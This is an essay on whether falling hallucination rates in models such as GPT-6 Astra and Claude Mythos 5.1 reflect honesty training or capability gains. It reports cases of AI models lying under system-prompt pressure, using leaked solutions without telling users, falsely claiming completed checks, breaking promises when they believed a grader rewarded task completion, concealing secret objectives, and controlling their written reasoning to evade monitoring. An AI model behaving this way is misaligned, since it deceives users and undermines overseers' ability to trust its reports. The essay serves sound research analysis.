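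OpenAI's results suggest that this bias doesn't explain most of the improvement. The bias should be strongest on the user-flagged conversations, yet GPT-5.5 Instant improved less there (37.3%) than on high-stakes prompts (52.5%). GPT-5.6 Sol improved by roughly 60% on all three sets, and Luna improved about as much on typical fact-heavy conversations as on flagged ones. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI selected difficult prompts for the other sets too, and if it used earlier models to judge difficulty, the same bias would affect all three.

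User-flagged conversations also over-represent errors that users can notice. Someone who asks about a film they have seen may catch a wrong director's name, while someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug is likely to accept a wrong dose. A model could improve on prompts where users can spot errors without improving on prompts where they can't.

OpenAI reported two measures for GPT-6 Astra on this set: whether the model makes any factual error, and whether it repeats the specific error that the user flagged. Astra improved on both. The first measure is better evidence because a model can avoid a particular false answer by giving a different false one. For example, if a user had flagged "Jitari Malla" as a wrong answer for the tenth king of Nepal, a new model that named another wrong king would improve on the second measure but not the first.

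Repeated use of a test can also inflate scores. OpenAI describes these prompts as providing "a sensitive research signal over time", and it used user-flagged conversations again in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026). Developers usually train several candidate versions before a release. If they choose the one with the fewest errors on a test, its score will be partly due to luck, and the model will look better on that test than on new prompts of the same kind.

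### When the test changes

Developers often revise a test or update an older model between reports. In May, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable replies to 90.4% of prompts in a test of hateful content, and GPT-5.5 Instant to 82.7%. In August, it reported 100% for both. These scores show how much a model's published result can change in three months, although they don't measure factual accuracy. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different reports.

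A model's name may also cover several versions. The August report lists the original GPT-5.5 Instant separately from its May and June updates. In a test using requests for gory content, the three versions gave acceptable replies to 60.4%, 79.7% and 82.7% of prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol also has two versions, because the August version replaced the July one in ordinary chats but not in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A statement that a new model makes fewer errors than "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore be a comparison with either version.

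*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company made its false-premise test harder and reran an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the new version. Mythos Preview rejected the false premise in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6. These scores can be compared with each other, but not with scores from earlier reports, which used the easier version.

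Errors by the grading model can make progress look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the true share of false claims falls from 4% to 2%, but the grader also wrongly marks about 2% of claims as false for both models. The measured rate then falls from about 6% to 4%, a drop of a third instead of a half. If the grader and the newer model learned the same misconceptions, the grader would accept some of that model's false claims, which could overstate the improvement.

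If developers can download a test, its questions and answers may also end up in a model's training text, either by accident or because a developer trains on them without disclosing it. The model can then memorise the answers, which raises its accuracy on the test by more than its general knowledge improves. The midpoint split counts this difference as a gain in accuracy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the choice of questions might affect a score. The two products use the same trained model, but Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57 when Anthropic tested it on the public portion of AA-Omniscience, while Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at 46 on its own leaderboard. The model's training data extend to June 2026, after Jackson and colleagues introduced the test, so they might include the public questions,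 which could have contributed to the 11-point gap. The public questions might also be easier, or the two organisations might have used different settings. If models whose training ended before the questions were published show the same gap, memorisation is unlikely to be the reason.

Safeguards could also lower a newer model's measured error rate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how, when Anthropic's automatic filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, an evaluator using the programming interface received a refusal instead of an answer. The evaluator could score this as a failure or send the prompt to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. If a grader on a factual test counted refusals as abstentions, the error rate and the conditional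 hallucination rate would fall, even though the filter's decision did not depend on whether the model knew the answer.

### When scores move apart

GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of honesty as well as factual accuracy. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra did, for example by claiming to have run a check that it hadn't. In another test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra did.

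Knowing more facts would hardly help a model admit that its search tool is broken, so the tenfold difference is good evidence that Astra's behaviour changed. The cause could well be Astra's training, in which OpenAI penalised cheating and used worked examples of its guidelines. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the factual errors disappeared for the same reason.

Comparing releases is more informative when their scores move in different directions, as they did between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 did better on most of Anthropic's capability tests. On AA-Omniscience, however, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was lower than Mythos 5's by less than the margin of error, and higher than that of every other Claude model tested.

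A net score alone would have hidden this change. A score of 57 could mean that a model got 57% of questions right and none wrong, or 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong, or anything in between.

The net scores are nearly equal, so Mythos 5.1's correct and wrong answers must have increased by about the same number. For example, if it abstained on 10 fewer questions out of every 100, it got about 5 more right and 5 more wrong. If its knowledge hadn't changed, the extra answers were right about half the time, the rate at which AA-Omniscience's scoring gives answering and abstaining the same expected score. Training that made the model slightly less cautious would be enough to produce this result.

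The results fit equally well if the model learned the answers to 3 of those 10 questions and guessed at the other 7, getting 2 right and 5 wrong. In that case, it would know more but also guess much more recklessly. Comparing the two models' forced accuracy would help to distinguish the two cases.

Either way, Mythos 5.1 made more false statements on these questions than a less capable predecessor, as OpenAI's o3 had when it followed o1.

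Mythos 5.1 also scored lower for honesty on MASK, the test for lying under pressure, than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the lower score to cases in which the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, steered it towards a false claim. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It identified the claim as false in its reasoning, but made it anyway because of the instructions and because it classed the request as "low-harm".

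The model had the right belief about the moon landing each time, so these replies weren't honest mistakes or guesses, and teaching it more about the subject would not have prevented them. Even if some of the replies are better described as role-play than as lies, the releases differ in what the model would assert.

Anthropic's explanation relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why it answered as it did. According to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Even accurate reasoning would only explain the model's reasons for its answer, without identifying which change in training made it more compliant.

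Scores from earlier releases make it hard to explain the fall by capability alone. Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% on MASK and Mythos Preview scored 95.4%. *Honesty & Hallucinations* says this recovered ground that Opus 4.6 had lost. Anthropic uses 904 public prompts for this test, so chance would typically move a score near 95% by no more than about 1.4 points in either direction. The scores of successive Claude models have therefore fallen, risen and fallen again by more than sampling error is likely to explain. It would be hard to account for both the rise and the falls if greater capability always made models lie more, as the correlation that Ren and colleagues found might suggest, or always made them lie less. Other changes in training must have had a substantial effect, though they could have worked partly through abilities such as following instructions more closely.

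Mythos 5.1 did better on a different set of tests, in which Anthropic had two AI models investigate its behaviour in about 2,100 scenarios each. It misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models did. It also made fewer false claims to have completed a task and was less sycophantic. These tests mostly measure whether a model misleads users without being told to, while the fall in its MASK score came from cases where it was instructed to make a false statement. Training could easily improve one kind of honesty and weaken the other.

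An overall score can hide such opposing changes. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, similar to Opus 4.8's. Two models can have similar averages even if one lies more when instructed to and the other more often falsely claims to have finished work.

Scores can diverge because of measurement errors rather than a real change in the model. On user-flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were more accurate than GPT-5.4's. But on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI's checks for deception found more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations caused false alarms and affected the two models differently. For instance, if a name is deleted from the user's message, a grader might think the model invented the details that went with it.

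To estimate how far its procedure could distort the results, OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's original replies to users with new replies the same model gave to the same kind of prompts. The rates of misbehaviour differed. Since the model hadn't changed, the difference had to come from the way OpenAI reran the conversations. A difference of that size between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would be weak evidence that either model was more honest.

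## Does the cause of the decline show whether honesty is tractable?

Nobody has published enough evidence to determine how much of the fall in false statements came from honesty training. People who plan or fund research want to know partly because they hope the answer will show whether honesty is tractable, meaning that extra effort on it would produce a good deal of progress. Knowing what caused past progress helps them judge this, but less than one might expect.

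### Past credit and future progress

Suppose the error rate of leading models would fall from 50% to 30% over two years with no honesty research, only because models came to know more. With ten honesty researchers it would fall to 20%, and with twenty, to 18%. If ten people did the work, honesty research would account for 10 points of the 30-point decline. But a funder deciding whether to hire ten more needs to know how much further they would lower the error rate, which is 2 points.

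The share of a past decline credited to research can also make a problem look harder than it is. If only one researcher had worked on honesty and the error rate had fallen 21 points to 29%, the research would deserve credit for 1 of those points, but nine more researchers could still have removed another 9.

The first 20 points of progress in this example would come anyway. Neglectedness is separate and depends on how few people already work on a problem. If companies would hire the next ten researchers themselves, an outside funder who pays for them changes nothing, even if their work succeeds.

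### Two arguments from the same record

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Models make fewer false statements than they did.
2. Honesty-specific work caused much of the fall.
3. Success against factual errors predicts success against deliberate deception.

Some people infer from the decline in false statements that honesty is tractable, including the kind that matters most for safety. Others attribute the decline to capability gains. If they are right, false statements would have declined without any honesty research, so the decline would be weak evidence that such research works.

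Even if the rival argument is right, it doesn't show that honesty is intractable. Honesty research may have contributed little because it doesn't work or because few people did it, and the fall in errors looks the same either way.

The first premise holds for most of the errors that developers count, despite exceptions such as OpenAI's o3, which made more false statements than o1. But the tests that support it cover a narrow range of behaviour. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks that test for misleading output. All of them test fabrication (producing false content). Only nine test omission, where a model leaves out something the user needs to know, and three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Fabrication could have become rarer while omission and misleading framing stayed as common as before, and few of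 the benchmarks would have shown it.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

Honesty training can cause a large fall in errors. In the TruthRL experiment, changing the reward for abstaining lowered Llama's error rate by more than 40 percentage points. But adding a capability can also have a large effect, as when a search tool cut o3's error rate on SimpleQA from 51% to 5%. Frontier developers have used both methods, so honesty training plausibly caused much of the overall decline, but nobody has shown that it caused most of it.

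The optimist will find it harder to say whether commercial pressure would have produced the same training without safety researchers. Customers give companies a strong reason to reduce errors. A lawyer who cites an invented case will blame the product, and OpenAI advertises lower hallucination rates when it replaces ChatGPT's default model. Meta introduced knowledge probing, a form of abstention training, while building Llama 3, a general-purpose model. Even without safety researchers, some company would probably still have thought of rewarding "I don't know".

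Other commercial pressures favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers compete on tests that give no credit for abstaining, and an assistant that often declines to answer may lose users to one that doesn't. Developers also have most reason to fix the errors that customers notice and dislike. But users may like being told they are right, and a travel company may want its chatbot to repeat what its brochure says, even if the brochure names the wrong king of Nepal. Market pressure on developers could therefore reduce wrong answers without reducing these forms of dishonesty.

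Safety researchers have contributed to measurement as well as training. *Truthful and honest AI*, which Evans wrote with input from Jacob Hilton, called for tests of truthfulness and honesty. Evans and Hilton also wrote TruthfulQA with one other researcher. Companies later built their own tests of factual accuracy, including SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, so such tests would probably have appeared without safety researchers. Companies have a less obvious commercial reason to build a test of lying, such as MASK.

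Honesty training has the same effect on a model no matter who proposes it. If companies would have introduced it on their own, honesty is no less tractable, but factual errors are less neglected. An outside funder would then do better to support work on kinds of dishonesty that companies have little reason to fix.

### What fewer guesses are worth

Capability gains change how much honesty training can still reduce the error rate. The error rate is (1 − a) × h, where a is accuracy and h is the conditional hallucination rate. The table shows the effect of halving h at two levels of accuracy.

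| | 40% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with h at 0.9 | 54% | 9% |
| Error rate with h at 0.45 | 27% | 4.5% |
| Points of error removed | 27 | 4.5 |
| Share of errors removed | Half | Half |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong, before → after | 57% → 40% | 9% → 5% |

The same improvement in behaviour removes 27 points of error from the less accurate model and 4.5 from the more accurate one. A researcher would conclude that honesty training had lost most of its value if they counted points, but that it worked equally well on both models if they counted the share of each model's errors it removed.

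For someone trying to prevent harm, the number of false statements matters more than either figure, and that number depends on how much people use the model. If people ask the more accurate model six times as many questions, halving h prevents the same number of false statements in both cases. Each remaining error may also do more harm, because people who find a model right nine times out of ten are less likely to check its answers.

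On difficult questions, the best models are well short of 90% accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of AA-Omniscience questions right and 22% wrong, so halving its h would cut its error rate by 11 percentage points. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only about 5% wrong, so halving its already low h would cut its error rate by 2 to 3 points.

As models learn more, training against guessing has fewer errors left to remove, but training against lying may have more, because a model that knows more has more beliefs to contradict. Suppose a model under pressure to deceive lies in 30% of the cases where it has a belief. Training that halved this rate would reduce lying by 6 percentage points if the model had beliefs about 40% of the questions, and by 13.5 points if it had beliefs about 90%.

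### From wrong answers to deliberate deception

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton made an early case for the third premise. He proposed building language models that rarely state falsehoods and still compete with the best systems of their time, as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most tasks. It is reasonable to hope that this practice transfers, because a model that guesses and a model that lies both assert something they don't believe, so training that ties assertions to beliefs could help with both.

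Shi and colleagues argue that the two problems need different remedies. They imagine a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model might lack accurate information, it might agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it might have an objective that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Better calibration and different rewards should help with ignorance and flattery. If a model deceives in pursuit of an objective, Shi and colleagues think developers need to constrain its objectives, limit its awareness of its situation and detect when its goals diverge from the developers' goals.

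They also expect deliberate deception to become more dangerous as models become more capable. However, they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and accept that a single false statement can have both kinds of cause. If so, some remedies could work on both.

A more practical obstacle is that developers have to identify lies before they can penalize them, which is harder than checking a birthday against a reference answer. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on lies that open models had told, then tested them on cases unlike the training examples. The detectors barely beat models that had only been told to look for lies, and larger models with such instructions often did better than the detectors.

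### A true answer with an undisclosed source

A model can also mislead a user without making a factual error. Anthropic gave Claude models coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files, for example in a newer release of the software or in an earlier change that someone had reversed. It tested whether a model that used such a solution would tell the user where it came from.

In 70.1% of cases, Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. Anthropic plots one rate for all tasks and another for tasks in which the model found the answer, and its text doesn't specify which one is 70.1%. Either way, more knowledge would hardly lower the rate, since a model that has just copied a solution from a file has the source in its context.

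The evidence suggests that honesty is not a single trait. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier models did. Claude Opus 5 lied less than Mythos 5.1 on MASK, but it more often used leaked answers without saying so. Training that stops a model from stating falsehoods evidently does not necessarily make it volunteer awkward truths.

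The test is weaker evidence about intent, because a programmer who finds a working fix in a project's own history might see no need to disclose it, and the same could be true of a model. Anthropic's sample was also too small to reliably distinguish Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5, which had a somewhat lower rate.

### Honest when the grader rewards it

A model might also behave honestly only because it expects a grader to reward honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

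The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then had each copy promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and gave it a coding task it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

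| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. They also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference as training went on, while its responses to conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less.

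This is a serious problem for the third premise. Suppose a developer rewards a model for replying "I don't know" when it is unsure. The model might learn to report its uncertainty, or to give whatever reply the grader rewards. Its error rate would fall by the same amount either way. The difference would matter later, when no grader was checking or when the model thought the grader wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training may not solve this, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward on the new tasks too.

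The same table also supports a more optimistic reading. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time, less often than the early version did. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to rewards, including rewards for honesty, so developers who can score honesty accurately may be able to train for it effectively. This is more encouraging for things graders can check, such as birthdays and coding tests, than for lies they can't detect.

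The experiment doesn't measure how often the released o3 lies, because it tested an early version and OpenAI gives its finished models safety training. The invented documents also made honesty more salient than usual. After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early version broke its promise much less often than before.

### Does honesty training carry over?

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) provides the best evidence that training a model to admit factual errors can also affect deliberate concealment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted, when asked, that it was false. In the other half, it gave a right answer and confirmed it. None of the exchanges involved hidden goals.

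The researchers then gave the model four longer tasks and told it to conceal a secret objective in each. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one, and falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases where it had none. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

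Li and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that bears directly on whether the cause of the decline matters. They collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. They trained one copy to judge answers to these questions by the truth and another by what the model believed. The effect on hidden objectives mostly disappeared in the copy trained to use the truth, but much of it remained in the copy trained to use the model's beliefs.

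If this holds more widely, a fall in errors would predict little about whether models will conceal things if it came from better knowledge, and more if it came from training models to report their beliefs. This is one experiment on one model, but it is a good reason to work out how much each cause contributed to the decline.

After the fine-tuning, the model still completed its secret objectives about as often as before, and it was no easier for a monitoring model to catch in the act. When a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. The developer had also given the order to keep the objective secret, so some confessions may reflect disobedience rather than honesty, though the researchers doubt that this was the main reason. A model might also find it harder to describe an objective it acquired in training than one written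 in its prompt.

Other experiments suggest that honesty training carries over, but that the effect can weaken a good deal:

- *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, an online summary of research at Anthropic, covers five settings in which models state things they believe to be false. General honesty fine-tuning raised their honesty from 27% to 65%.
- *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that deception went from 21% to 17–18% after such training, with a margin of error wide enough to include no change. In one example, a model that had lied to a customer who was owed a refund stopped doing so after the training.
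- OpenAI and Apollo Research taught models explicit rules against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of their own. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models*, misbehaviour fell about thirtyfold in controlled tests, but deception only halved in scenarios that resembled real ChatGPT use.

Methods that act on a model's internal activity have a mixed record too. CASAL greatly reduced guessing. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about which side it was on in a game. They turned up and down individual features of the model's activity that an automatic process had labelled as related to deception. None of these adjustments stopped the lies, but the labels may have been wrong, so the result doesn't rule out using this method against lies.

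Capability gains might also reduce lying. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models were more honest when they reasoned before answering, and more so the longer they reasoned. It proposes that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, and so more likely to change with further reasoning. If this is right, the rival argument partly holds even for deception. But greater capability doesn't reliably have this effect. Ren and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest, and their later analysis linked more training compute to more lying.

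Progress may also be harder to verify in more capable models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had changed Astra's training in several ways to reduce this behaviour. But Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The improvement is probably real, since OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra oversteps restrictions less often than Sol. However, a fall in flags is weaker evidence of improvement when a model can hide more of its misbehaviour.

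### Where the effort should go

Researchers disagree about what to do next, partly because they disagree about what capability gains will fix. adamk and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote *Safetywashing*, advise safety researchers to focus on problems that don't shrink as models grow, and to leave the others to capabilities researchers. They worry that if AI begins to automate AI research, safety work may get only a small share of computing power, and that researchers could waste it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

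On this view, evidence that capability caused most of the decline is a reason to work on honesty in the narrow sense. Researchers could rely on scale to improve accuracy and build separate tests for honesty and calibration. But the set of problems that scale won't fix may change. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA scores followed scale less closely among weaker models than they do now, and they think sycophancy may also come to follow scale more closely.

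Their ideal is a training method that makes safety improve along with capability. If researchers found one for honesty, every later gain in capability would also make models more honest. Someone who looked only at the correlation between capability and honesty might then credit scale and conclude that honesty research had been unnecessary.

Kalai and colleagues would start by changing mainstream tests to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. They treat guessing mainly as a problem of incentives. Researchers already know how to train models to abstain, so progress would depend on persuading the people who run influential tests to change their scoring. The change could reduce guessing across the industry with little extra work. It would not address the leaked answers in Anthropic's test, because a grader would mark the copied solutions correct.

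*Truthful AI* proposes norms or laws that hold AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than those applied to people, with the standards rising over time. A developer could meet such a standard through better knowledge or more honest reporting, so regulators wouldn't need to know which had improved. Rising standards would keep pressure on developers as capability gains made the existing ones easy to meet. Testing compliance would still be hard for claims that nobody can readily check.

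Some critics doubt that anyone can sort the research into alignment and capabilities. Richard Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* that these are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. Researchers can measure whether a model has become more honest or more knowledgeable, but the same work may have made it both. A single reinforcement learning run can teach a model to recall more facts and to abstain from answering, so assigning that run to one field would be arbitrary.

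*Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, makes a similar case using chess. If alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a chess program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned. The post also cites a 2018 proposal from OpenAI in which AI systems debate each other to help people judge their claims. OpenAI intended the method to improve safety, but it also made image classification more accurate.

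A commenter on *Alignment and capabilities* replied that the line between the two isn't fuzzy if "alignment" refers only to methods that keep working after AI becomes much more capable than people. By that standard, the commenter wrote, progress in alignment has been much harder than progress in capabilities. Most abstention training uses reference answers to identify wrong replies, so it would meet the standard only if it also worked on questions whose answers no person could check.
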